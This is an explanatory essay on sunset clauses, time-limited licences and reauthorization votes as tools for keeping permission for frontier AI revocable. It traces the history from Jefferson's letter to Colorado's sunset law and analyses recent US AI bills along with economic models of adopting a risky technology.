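# Sunset clauses and periodic reauthorization for transformative technologies

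## What a revocable authorization is and where the idea comes from

A revocable authorization is a public permission that the public can still withdraw, in practice as well as in law. Permission for a new technology can become impossible to withdraw in practice because, by the time the drawbacks are plain, people have jobs in the new industry, other businesses rely on its products, and the skills and equipment it replaced are gone. Legislatures have written permissions intended to be revocable for at least five centuries, mostly for taxes, troops and government agencies. People debating whether to permit the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are now applying the idea to a new and harder case.

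### The basic terms

A transformative technology is one that changes the economy, the state or daily life on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Electricity did so, and advanced AI may. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all thinking tasks, which is roughly how the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal of October 2025, uses the word. Definitions vary, however. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarizes a US bill of September 2026 that would also cover systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks.

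An ordinary law stays in force until somebody repeals it, but a sunset clause ends a law, power or permission on a set date unless someone acts to extend it. Reauthorization is the decision, by vote or by licence, to extend it. The overseers are the legislators, regulators, courts and voters who have a say in that decision. The default is what happens if they decide nothing. Most of a sunset clause's effect comes from the default, because legislatures are busy and divided and often decide nothing. The clause shifts the burden of winning a vote from the people who want change to the people who want things to continue as they are.

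In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier starts with the simplest kind of sunset clause, under which a law expires automatically. More elaborate clauses set a trial period followed by a vote, and their drafters must choose the length of the trial, the criteria for judging it and the majority needed to extend the law. They must also choose whether an extension starts another term or makes the law permanent, in which case the law is tested only once.

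### Four ways to keep a permission open to withdrawal

Expiry dates are one family of tools among several. Four means recur, and each has a household equivalent:

- A time-limited licence gives its holder permission until a date. A driving licence with an expiry date works this way, and so does the licence of a nuclear reactor. The holder applies again or stops.
- An approval gate is a point at which a project must stop until it has shown that it meets a stated condition. An electrician leaves the wall open until the building inspector has seen the wiring.
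- A reauthorization vote puts the decision to a body of people rather than to an official with a file. A town might approve a library tax for five years, after which the tax ends unless residents vote for it again.
- Shutdown capacity is the technical, legal and economic ability to stop using a technology at bearable cost. A family that installs a gas boiler but keeps the wood stove and the chimney in working order can turn off the gas in January.

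The family with the stove has the practical ability to stop using a technology, which the other three means cannot supply. Any national legislature has the legal right to ban private cars next year, but in a country of suburbs and motorways it has very little practical ability to do so, because people could not get to work and shops could not get staff. The obstacle is dependence, the degree to which stopping a technology would harm a society that has come to use it. An expiry date protects the legal right to refuse and guarantees an occasion to use it, but does not by itself reduce dependence. Overseers who reach the date without shutdown capacity may find that refusal would do more damage than renewal.

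Practical ability can also fail for a purely political reason. The legislature might never get round to acting, even if stopping would be easy and a majority wanted it. The early history of sunset clauses is mostly about this failure.

### Temporary powers before 1789

Historians dispute where sunset clauses began. *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020), a short history in the British magazine Prospect, finds the first philosophical mention in Plato's *Laws* and the first practice in the Roman Republic, where the Senate's powers to collect special taxes and activate troops were limited in time and extent. Rome also shows that a strong enough leader can remove a time limit. The Republic had a temporary office of dictator, which Julius Caesar revived as a sham title. A book review on I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, traces the Republic's end to that abuse. In early 44 BC Caesar became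 dictator in perpetuity.

English parliaments were putting end dates into statutes by 1500, and by the end of the sixteenth century the practice was routine. The last six parliaments of Elizabeth I made sixty-six acts perpetual and set a time limit on thirty-one, of which twenty-three ran only until the next parliament had finished a session. Temporary acts were easier to end because parliament renewed expiring laws in batches and could leave one off the list. Opponents of a perpetual act had to get a repeal bill through parliament, with the same expense and delay as any other bill.

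Later parliaments set short terms for the most dangerous powers they granted. From 1689 to 1777, acts suspending habeas corpus (a prisoner's right to have a court examine the detention) lasted five months on average, according to Prospect. By 1811 a House of Commons standing order, reproduced by UK Parliament, required every temporary law to state its precise duration in its title and in a separate clause at the end. The young United States adopted the practice of setting expiry dates. Its Sedition Act of 1798, which made certain criticism of the government a crime, expired on 3 March 1801, the last day of John Adams's presidency.

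### Jefferson's nineteen years and Madison's reply

These practices had little theory behind them. The theory came in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789 in which Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind the next. The earth, he wrote, belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its fruits without owning it outright. He reasoned that a man who holds land for life has no natural right to burden it with debts for his successors, because he could then use up the income of several generations in advance. Jefferson then argued that a generation cannot do this either, since it has no more rights than the individuals in it.

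Jefferson then worked out how long a generation lasts. If everyone turned 21 on the same day and died on the same day, he reckoned, they could bind themselves for 34 years. Real generations overlap, so he took the term to run until a majority of the adults alive at the start had died. He used a French mortality table to model a society with 23,994 births a year and, at any time, 348,417 people over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded up and concluded that every debt, every law and every constitution "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". He wanted copyrights and patents to last 19 years too, instead of 14.

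Jefferson anticipated the objection that a law needs no end date if the next generation can repeal it. He answered that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent". It would be if a majority could always get its way "fairly and without impediment", but no actual government makes that possible. The people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, factions capture the councils, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal faces checks. A majority can therefore have the legal right to repeal a law without the practical ability to do so. This argument is the part of the letter that has lasted best. Unlike the 19-year figure, it does not depend on a doubtful claim about natural rights or a table of French deaths.

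James Madison's reply of 4 February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, was more sympathetic than people usually remember. He called the principle a "salutary curb" on a generation tempted to burden its successors, and would have liked Congress to adopt it in some form. But he also raised objections, several of which bear directly on technology.

The living inherit the improvements the dead made as well as the earth itself, and Madison thought they owed something in return. Some debts, such as the cost of repelling a conquest, benefit people not yet born and might take longer than 19 years to repay. Property rights that rested on an expiring law would lose value as the date approached, which would discourage steady investment and let shrewd people profit from the confusion. A government that had to be re-founded on schedule might also lapse before it was renewed, leaving nobody in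 charge.

Madison granted Jefferson's premise that obstacles to legislation make repeal a weaker protection against oppression than a fresh chance to reject the law. But he argued that the same obstacles also hinder renewal, so good laws would lapse along with bad ones. He preferred to infer "tacit assent" from the absence of protest, because otherwise people who came of age after a law passed would be bound by it only if they expressly agreed.

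Both men therefore reasoned from the same fact, that legislatures find it hard to act, but they disagreed about which failure to fear. Which is worse depends on how much harm an unwanted continuation would do compared with an unwanted lapse. For a technology, the harm from a lapse tends to grow every year as people build on the permission, so Madison's objection is weak when the permission is new and gets stronger as it ages.

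### Colorado's sunset law

In 1976 Colorado passed a law that turned end dates from an occasional measure into a standing system. The citizens' lobby Common Cause says its members drafted the law. The word "sunset" in this sense also seems to come from Colorado, according to LegiSource's *Sunset Review*, which cites the state's regulatory department. The law was aimed at bureaucracy. In the statute's text, published on FindLaw, the legislature objects to the growing number of agencies and rules and finds that regulators "tend to become unnecessarily restrictive".

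*Legislative Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Woodard and Howe, 1989) describes the mechanism as a staggered timetable on which each regulatory agency comes up for review and then ceases to exist unless the legislature passes a new law to renew it. In Colorado, according to the General Assembly, an agency that is not renewed continues for one more year to wind up its affairs, and must refund part of the fee for any licence that was due to outlast it. The drafters thus saw that even a small state board needs time to shut down after the decision to close it. Under the same rules, a new advisory committee can last at most ten years without renewal, but once it has passed its first sunset date, legislators may continue it indefinitely, which takes it out of the sunset system.

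Other states quickly copied the idea. Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) counted 35 states with sunset laws within six years, a third of which had already extended them to more agencies. By the 1990s enthusiasm had faded and several states had repealed or replaced their laws, as Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* recounts. Research on whether such laws work is mixed. Congress never adopted sunset as a general system. A Mercatus Center study quotes the political scientist J. W. Drury, who thought the size of the federal government made widespread use impossible. Congress does use sunset clauses selectively, notably for emergency powers, where WFD (2022), a British foundation that supports parliaments abroad, judges such clauses "often ineffective" at ending the powers.

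Colorado's model needs care when applied to a technology, because the regulator is what expires. If the legislature does nothing, the trade continues with less supervision.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

AI has revived these questions because many leading companies say they aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. Governments disagree about whether to let them. In September 2026 world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the AI race. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute while asking for practical solutions. President Trump told the same assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

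The best-known demand is the Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of 22 October 2025. Its first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and the total later passed 71,000. In March 2023 the Institute had asked developers for a six-month pause, but none of the major companies complied (O'Brien 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). The 2025 statement sets conditions instead of an end date. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

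In the vocabulary above, this is an approval gate. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described it similarly, as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense." The default is strict, since the prohibition stays if nobody decides anything. But the text does not specify who would certify the consensus or how much support counts as strong. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the Institute's own poll found 64% of Americans against development until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That result measures public support for the gate but does not establish how much scientific agreement should be required to open it.

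The Statement also sets no time limit on permission once it is given, and no procedure for restoring the ban if scientists change their minds or public support declines. This is a gap because "will be done safely" is a forecast, and much of the evidence against a forecast arrives after people have acted on it. Jefferson did not accept the power to repeal a law as equivalent to an expiry date, and the same objection applies to a defender who could reply that whoever lifts a ban can impose it again.

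A better defence is that an expiry date could not restore control over a superintelligence that had escaped it, so the gate would be the only safeguard worth drafting. Prince Harry, who also signed, added a note that ends "There is no second chance." This argument is persuasive for extinction and loss of control. But the Statement's preamble also lists economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties, which could develop slowly under systems that still obeyed their operators. A second decision some years later could do a great deal to limit those harms.

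*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a longer list of principles that the Institute and many other groups endorsed in March 2026, partly fills the gap. It repeats the two conditions, but requires only consensus that superintelligence "can" be built safely, which is a weaker test than "will". It also says humans should have the "authority and capacity" to override AI systems, and calls for an off-switch on powerful systems and no irreversible loss of human agency over the future. However, it contains no expiry date or renewal vote. The off-switch also belongs to the operators of a particular system, who may be able to turn it off immediately even if hospitals, banks and ministries have come to depend on it too much to go a day without it.

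## Deciding what expires: the permission or the restriction

When a permission expires, the technology has to stop that day, whereas when a restriction expires, the technology continues under fewer rules. Most of the expiry dates in recent American AI bills apply to restrictions, as those in Colorado's sunset law did. A voter who hears only that a bill contains a sunset clause cannot tell whether the clause will make the technology easier or harder to stop.

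### The law behind the permission

US law forbids running a nuclear power plant without a licence, so a plant must shut down when that permission ends. The 1994 federal assault weapons ban was a restriction that Congress set to expire after ten years. When it lapsed in 2004, manufacturers could again sell the guns to the public under federal law. Supporters have since tried and failed to reinstate the ban, as the legal scholars Kristen Underhill and Ian Ayres (2022) note in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*.

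A permission can expire only if the activity is otherwise prohibited. Most new technologies start out legal because nobody has banned them, and US federal law contains no general ban on training or releasing a frontier AI model, so Congress has no permission to set an expiry date for. Legislators who want AI developers to reapply periodically must first pass a prohibition and then grant exceptions that expire. That is a much larger political step than adding an expiry date to an audit bill, which probably explains why proposals for expiring oversight are more common than proposals for expiring permissions.

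Pre-emption, by which a federal law bars the states from regulating a subject, complicates the distinction between permission and restriction because it restricts the regulators. When it expires, the states can act again, and the technology may face more rules than before.

### The arithmetic of defaults

The choice matters more when the law is harder to change. Suppose three bodies must all agree to any change, as the House, the Senate and the president normally must in the United States. Suppose also that each independently favours letting the technology continue with probability 0.6.

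A permanent permission ends only if all three bodies want to end it. If each independently wants to end it with probability 0.4, all three do with probability 0.4³, or about 6%, so the permission has about a 94% chance of surviving. A permission that needs renewal survives only if all three want to keep it, which has a probability of 0.6³, or about 22%. The bodies' opinions of the technology are the same in both cases. The 72-point gap is the probability that they disagree, in which case a permanent permission continues and one that needs renewal expires.

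The same sum works for restrictions, with each body still favouring a free run for the technology with probability 0.6:

| What is in force | If the bodies disagree | Chance that the technology runs on freely |
|---|---|---|
| Permission with no end date | Technology continues | 94% |
| Permission that needs renewal | Technology stops | 22% |
| Restriction that needs renewal | Restriction ends | 94% |
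| Restriction with no end date | Restriction stays | 22% |

To a company that wants to keep operating, an expiring restriction is as good as a permanent permission, at least once the date arrives.

The weakest of these assumptions is that the three bodies decide independently. Representatives, senators and presidents belong to the same two parties, read the same polls and react to the same accidents. Suppose that with probability *c* the three bodies share the same opinion, and that otherwise they decide separately as before. The gap between the permanent and the expiring permission's chances of survival shrinks from 72 points to 72 × (1 − *c*). If *c* is one half, the permanent permission survives 77% of the time and the expiring one 41%. If the bodies always agree, both survive 60% of the time and the end date makes no difference.

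Divided government can have the opposite effect. Each body could favour the technology 60% of the time, yet the three might never all agree, because whenever two are in favour the third is against. In that extreme case, the permanent permission always survives and the expiring one is never renewed. An end date therefore has the most effect when opposing parties share power, and the least when one party controls all three bodies.

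The 0.6 figure will also rise as people come to depend on a technology, because all three bodies will become more reluctant to stop it. If each body has a 0.9 chance of favoring the technology, and they still decide independently, an expiring permission survives 73% of the time, so the expiry date protects the public much less than it did at the start. An expiring restriction survives only if all three bodies vote to keep it, which now happens one time in a thousand. A permanent restriction would still survive 27% of the time.

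The model leaves out supermajority rules, which make agreement even harder, and bargaining, in which a body that likes a law withholds its agreement to get something in return.

### Who pays for the second vote

In the legal scholar Jacob Gersen's account, as Underhill and Ayres summarize it, supporters accept an expiry date that so sharply cuts a law's chances of lasting because it makes the first vote easier to win. A permanent law requires all the political effort of enactment at the start, whereas a sunset clause defers some of it until renewal, and people give less weight to future effort.

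This account fits the incentives opponents face. A permanent law has to get past all three bodies only once and then stays in force by default, so its opponents have good reason to fight it at the start. Opponents of a temporary law can lose at first and still win later, because the law expires unless all three bodies renew it.

Who has to campaign for renewal depends on what expires. When a permission comes up for renewal, the task falls to the companies that hold it, which have had years to earn money from it and to find customers who would miss the product. Underhill and Ayres expect people who benefit from a law, or have come to rely on it, to join the effort to renew it. When a restriction comes up, the beneficiaries are mostly members of the public with a small stake each, and the regulated companies need to win over only one of the three bodies to block renewal. An expiring permission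 is therefore probably more likely to be renewed than the arithmetic alone suggests, and an expiring restriction less likely.

Some evidence suggests that end dates help bills pass. In a study described by Underhill and Ayres, Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel took a random sample of 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007–2009. About 31% of the bills had a time limit, and 13% of these became law, compared with 5% of the permanent bills. Using a statistical model, Fagan and Bilgel estimated that adding a sunset clause to a bill without other time limits raised its chance of passing by about 60%. The raw rates alone are weak evidence, because temporary bills may include more of the routine or urgent business that Congress passes anyway. The results also don't show whose minds the clause changed.

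### An experiment on sunset clauses

Underhill and Ayres tested this by experiment on 1,639 US adults, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read a description of one proposed law, which dealt with either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. The law came in a liberal, neutral or conservative version. It had no sunset clause, a standard clause under which it would expire in five years unless Congress renewed it, or a conditional clause under which it would expire in five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked. These combinations made 18 groups of about 91 people, who rated their support for the law on a seven-point scale.

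Across all the laws, neither kind of clause had a significant effect on support. The averages for particular groups were less uniform:

| Who judged which laws | No sunset | Standard sunset | Conditional sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, conservative laws | 3.54 | 3.87 | 3.92 |
| Everyone, neutral laws | 5.64 | 5.56 | 5.50 |
| Everyone, liberal laws | 4.75 | 4.49 | 4.68 |
| Liberals, conservative laws | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
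| Conservatives, liberal laws | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |

Underhill and Ayres found that an end date made liberals more willing to accept a conservative law but did not make conservatives more willing to accept a liberal one. They suggest that regular use of sunset clauses could make legislation more conservative over time.

The results fit equally well with another reading that bears more directly on technology, which is that an end date makes people readier to try a restriction but not a permission. Both conservative laws in the experiment were restrictions (heavier penalties for possessing drugs, and a requirement that many Medicaid recipients work or volunteer). Both liberal laws were grants (legal places to use drugs under medical supervision, and wider Medicaid coverage). Liberals giving way would not explain why conservatives' own support for the conservative laws also rose, from 4.48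 without a clause to 5.08 with the conditional one. The experiment was not designed to separate the two readings, so it would be worth repeating with conservative permissions and liberal restrictions.

Either way, the results are tentative. The participants were members of the public, who may react differently from legislators experienced with sunset clauses. The sample was large enough for the overall comparison but not for comparisons within each political camp, and Underhill and Ayres did not correct for running multiple tests. The safest conclusion is that a sunset clause does not reliably win over a law's opponents.

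The drafter of a conditional clause must also choose whether the law continues automatically after a favourable evaluation or still needs a vote. Underhill and Ayres point out that inertia helps keep the law in force under the first option but works against it under the second, where a law can pass its evaluation and still expire because Congress was busy.

### What would end under the AI proposals

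Four American proposals cover most of the possibilities. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2026), sets out a scheme for the government's own use of AI.

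| Proposal | What would end | When | If nobody then acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Federal oversight of frontier developers, and the bar on state laws | After three years | Federal audits stop; states may regulate again |
| S. 2938 | A federal testing programme | After seven years | Testing stops |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A pause on advanced AI | When a new department has staff and rules | The pause continues |
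| O'Keefe's scheme | Approval of one government use of AI | On any date Congress writes into the approval | The use becomes illegal again |

The Great American AI Act would make developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new model. It would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, a basis in law and $100 million a year. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that the three-year limit covers the center, the reports, the audits and the pre-emption. Licensed private auditors would start work a year after the act passed and report twice a year, so the public would get about two years of audits before the system lapsed.

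If the pre-emption and the audit requirement expire together, developers who dislike a patchwork of state laws would have a reason to ask Congress for an extension, and safety advocates could demand renewed audits in exchange. But nothing would stop a later Congress from extending the pre-emption alone. The pre-emption also covers only laws on developing AI models, so states remain free to regulate how people use them.

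The draft has not advanced as a whole. The law firm ArentFox Schiff reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers thought it unlikely to get out of committee. In July the draft's sponsors turned one part into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). That bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require yearly audits of large developers and outside assessments of the very largest. As of September, it had been referred to two House committees and had gone no further (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*).

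The FRONTIER Act shows how a restriction can shrink without expiring. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An official would have to reconsider that threshold at least every two years, and could raise it but not lower it. Raising it makes sense if ordinary models come to use that much computing power. But if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

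S. 2938 would require developers of AI systems above the same threshold to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. It would ban anyone from releasing such a system without taking part, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years "unless renewed by Congress".

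The end date applies to the programme, however, and the bill does not specify what happens to the ban on releasing systems outside it. Under a literal reading, every new release would be illegal after the seventh year, because developers would have no programme to join. A court would more likely conclude that the duty to join had lapsed along with the programme. One more sentence in the bill could settle whether releases must stop or may continue without testing, and drafters should add it. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced in September 2025.

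### Pauses that end with an event

The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on less capable advanced systems, which it defines as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and, as Roll Call reports, get final approval before releasing a system publicly.

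If the pause ends only when a certain event happens, delaying that event prolongs the pause. Opponents of AI could do this by refusing to fund the department or confirm its leaders, while developers would strongly want it staffed quickly, perhaps with people they like.

Frazier proposes the reverse, a "sunrise clause" under which a law takes effect only once the regulator has verified that it can enforce the law. Frazier's example is California's privacy agency, which fell behind its deadlines for writing rules before a court postponed enforcement of those rules. The Sanders–Casar bill also waits for a competent regulator, but it pauses the technology in the meantime. If the regulator never becomes competent, the technology stays unregulated under Frazier's clause and paused under the bill.

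Sanders had already used an even stricter default in S. 4214, a bill he introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to safeguard the public from AI. The restriction would end only if Congress acted, so gridlock would favour those who want to stop building.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that it has not passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to start again.

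### O'Keefe's default ban

O'Keefe's proposal comes closest to a permission that can truly expire. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", areas of government where AI could threaten the constitutional order and where remedies after the fact would come too late. The candidates are criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. Using AI in those areas would be illegal unless Congress had approved the particular system. Officials who wilfully broke the rule, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

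Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an unlawful order, and their consciences and careers give them reason to. An obedient AI system would have neither a conscience nor a career, and one system might eventually do the work of a whole department. The Senate already confirms department heads, and O'Keefe argues that the design of such a system would matter at least as much as who heads a department.

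The president would send Congress a proposal describing the system, its safeguards, its test results and its permitted users. The two sides would negotiate, and Congress would then pass an ordinary law approving the system's deployment. For riskier systems, Congress could add an end date, require regular reports, or make the approval void if the government broke any of the conditions. It could also list which later software changes were allowed. Testing, development and some narrow AI systems would need no special approval.

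In the three-body calculation, the president is the applicant and can be counted as a yes, so an approval needs only the House and the Senate. If each approves with the same probability of 0.6, it passes 36% of the time. O'Keefe concedes that members of Congress lack the knowledge to judge such systems, and proposes a technical office to address this. He also concedes that a gridlocked Congress might cripple the government's ability to function, but answers that automating the executive without stronger oversight would be disastrous. That is persuasive for prosecutions and domestic troops, where people already do the work and could continue without an AI system. It would be less persuasive for a service that had let its human staff go. Enacting the ban would also be awkward, since it needs the signature of a president whose powers it would limit, or enough votes to override a veto.

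### Should oversight expire?

Frazier argues for end dates on AI regulation because rules outlive their purpose. American truckers, for example, must set out warning triangles near a stopped truck. A driverless truck has nobody to do this, and regulators have yet to approve warning lights as a substitute, so a company might have to put someone in the cab. AI rules could become outdated faster, since a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations is only a proxy for what a model can do.

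Frazier admits that sunset clauses often disappoint. Sponsors may win over opponents by promising an honest review, but the temporary law can become permanent if the political mood changes or the evaluation omits something vital. Vague criteria also leave companies unsure whether a rule is worth preparing for. Frazier proposes that university law centres measure each law's effects before the vote.

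Some of Frazier's own evidence suggests that rules can be updated without expiring. Agencies in the George W. Bush years reviewed more than 1,300 regulations and changed few. But a later study of hundreds of reviews at 22 agencies in the Obama years found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time. Those rules stayed in force during the review. With or without a sunset clause, much seems to depend on whether the people in charge take the review seriously.

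The Cato Institute, which is usually skeptical of regulation, calls the three-year limit perhaps its greatest concern about the Great American AI Act. It worries that a complex system would be subject to "volatile political winds" and might end just as it had begun to work. Cato mainly wants predictable rules for companies. In June 2026 the government used an export-control order to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, and the company withdrew them from all customers to comply. Cato sees the act as a replacement for that kind of improvised control, which would presumably return if the act lapsed.

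The worry is more serious when it concerns safety. When the act expired after three years, banks and hospitals would still be using the models, but the officials who knew how to test them would be looking for other jobs. Many would probably leave before the act expired, much as Madison expected property to lose value when the law behind it was about to expire.

Frazier's argument is strongest for detailed technical requirements, and Cato's for the institution that enforces them. A drafter can satisfy both by making the requirements expire soon and the power to inspect permanent. If the power to inspect must also expire, the law can bar companies from releasing new models while the testing programme is out of force. That rule would deliberately adopt the literal reading of S. 2938. Developers would then support renewal, because a lapse would cost them money.

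The rule should apply only to new releases, at least at first. If it also switched off models already in use, a deadlock in Congress could shut down services that people needed, and legislators would feel pressure to renew the programme on whatever terms they could get.

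## Setting the length of the term

After deciding what will expire, the drafter has to choose when. The Great American AI Act would set a three-year term for federal oversight of AI, and S. 2938 would set a seven-year term for its testing programme. A new nuclear reactor in the United States can get a 40-year licence. Jefferson proposed that every law expire after 19 years.

A long term gives overseers time to see how a technology behaves and investors time to earn their money back. It also allows harm to build up for longer before anyone has to look at it, and gives the public more time to become dependent on the technology. Suppose a plant costs $100 million and earns $10 million a year, so it takes ten years to pay for itself, ignoring interest. Nobody will build it on a five-year licence unless they are confident of renewal, and if that confidence is justified, the expiry date is not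 much of a threat to them.

### Quasi-option value

Economists first put a value on keeping a choice open in work on wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could develop but never restore, when nobody knew how much later generations would value it. Leaving the land alone for now lets society use what it learns later, which it can't do once it has built. Preserving the land is therefore worth more than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests, and Arrow and Fisher called the extra amount quasi-option value. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

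The OECD lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Without uncertainty, there is nothing to find out. If people can fully undo a decision, they lose nothing by going ahead. And if no new information will arrive, waiting will not improve the decision.

The same reasoning applies to a revocable authorization. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, with a 20% chance that it also does harm of 100 in the second. A permanent permission has an expected value of 10 + 10 − (0.2 × 100), which is 0. Now suppose the permission expires after the first period, and a review then always detects whether the harm is coming. Overseers renew the permission only if it isn't, so the expected value rises to 10 + (0.8 × 10), or 18.

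Only part of that 18 comes from learning. The second period has an expected value of −10, so overseers who learned nothing would still do best to stop after the first, and doing so would be worth 10. The remaining 8 is the quasi-option value, the part that comes from learning.

Real reviews miss some harms. If the review catches the harm only half the time, there is a 10% chance that a harmful technology is renewed and causes a net loss of 90, so the permission is worth 18 − 9, or 9. That is slightly less than the 10 that overseers could have had by stopping the technology regardless of the review's findings. In this example, a review has to catch about 56% of harms for renewal after a clean result to make sense.

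Some of the harm may also come before the review. Even with a perfect review, the revocable permission is worth only 13 if a quarter of the 100 in harm comes first, and 8 if half does. If nine-tenths or more comes first, it is worth nothing, the same as the permanent permission.

Lengthening the first term usually makes the review better informed and lets more harm happen before it. The figures below are invented, and keep the benefits the same throughout, but they show why the best term is often somewhere in the middle:

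| First term | Chance that the review catches the harm | Share of harm done before the review | Value of the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 5% | 6.8 |
| Medium | 80% | 20% | 11.2 |
| Long | 100% | 60% | 6.0 |

If a technology does most of its damage before anyone can detect it, no term works well, and the drafter needs an approval gate instead. The example also assumes that stopping costs nothing, which becomes less realistic as people come to depend on the technology. And it assumes that the technology is adopted either fully or not at all, though adoption is usually gradual. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard conclusions need changing when development can be gradual.

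### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly society should adopt a risky technology. The model economy has many sectors, all using an old technology, and any sector can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random time, the damage is proportional to how powerful the technology has become, and some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back.

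Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it a little less likely. In the model, this learning happens at the same speed no matter how many sectors have switched.

A sector should switch to the technology when its immediate gain is greater than μ × λ × η × the loss if disaster strikes, where μ is the current probability that the technology will eventually cause a disaster, λ is the rate at which such a disaster would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would be unable to abandon the technology afterwards. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the gain from switching grows, so the least dangerous sectors switch first and the others follow at an increasing pace.

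Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it arrives, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back to the old technology, which improves by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

There are two reasons for a faster-improving technology to spread more slowly. It would do more damage if it went wrong, and when most of the benefits lie in a rapidly growing future, a short delay sacrifices comparatively little. The first sectors should still adopt it earlier, because it becomes worth having sooner. On these numbers, the formula has them switching after about 9 years with the faster technology and 18 with the slower one. The argument for slower adoption also applies only where the damage would exceed the benefits. In sectors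 where a disaster would do little damage, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies switch to a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A government can improve the outcome by letting low-damage sectors choose when to switch and barring high-damage sectors from switching until a set date. A drafter could likewise set a long licence term for AI that sorts photographs and a short one for AI that runs a power grid.

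The model can also be used to estimate how much overseers learn during a term. Under its assumptions, three quiet years reduce the probability that a disaster is coming from 20% to about 18%, seven reduce it to 15%, and forty to about 3%. So overseers who renew a three-year permission because nothing has gone wrong have very little evidence for doing so. But if a disaster would typically arrive within 2 years rather than 20, three quiet years would reduce the probability to about 5%. A drafter should therefore ask how long the feared harm would take to appear, and make the first term at least a good fraction of that, unless waiting that long would allow too much damage.

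### Learning by using the technology

The main objection to this model is that many harms of AI will show up only when people use it, as Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In Gans's own two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so slower adoption also slows learning.

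If society can reverse adoption, it should adopt fully at once or not at all. With a benefit of 10 per period, a possible harm of 100 per period and a 15% chance that the harm is real, the first period has an expected value of −5. But full adoption shows whether the harm is real, and an 85% chance of safely collecting 10 in the second period is worth 8.5, so the trial is worth running despite its expected loss in the first period.

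If adoption is irreversible, a planner who expects the technology to be beneficial should hold back somewhat in case it is not, while one who expects it to be harmful may still want to try it on a small scale to find out whether it is.

Decades earlier, the economist Michael Hanemann pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that Arrow and Fisher's original argument relied on the same assumption, that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge the issue but leave it for future work, noting that early adoption might either speed up learning or increase the risk.

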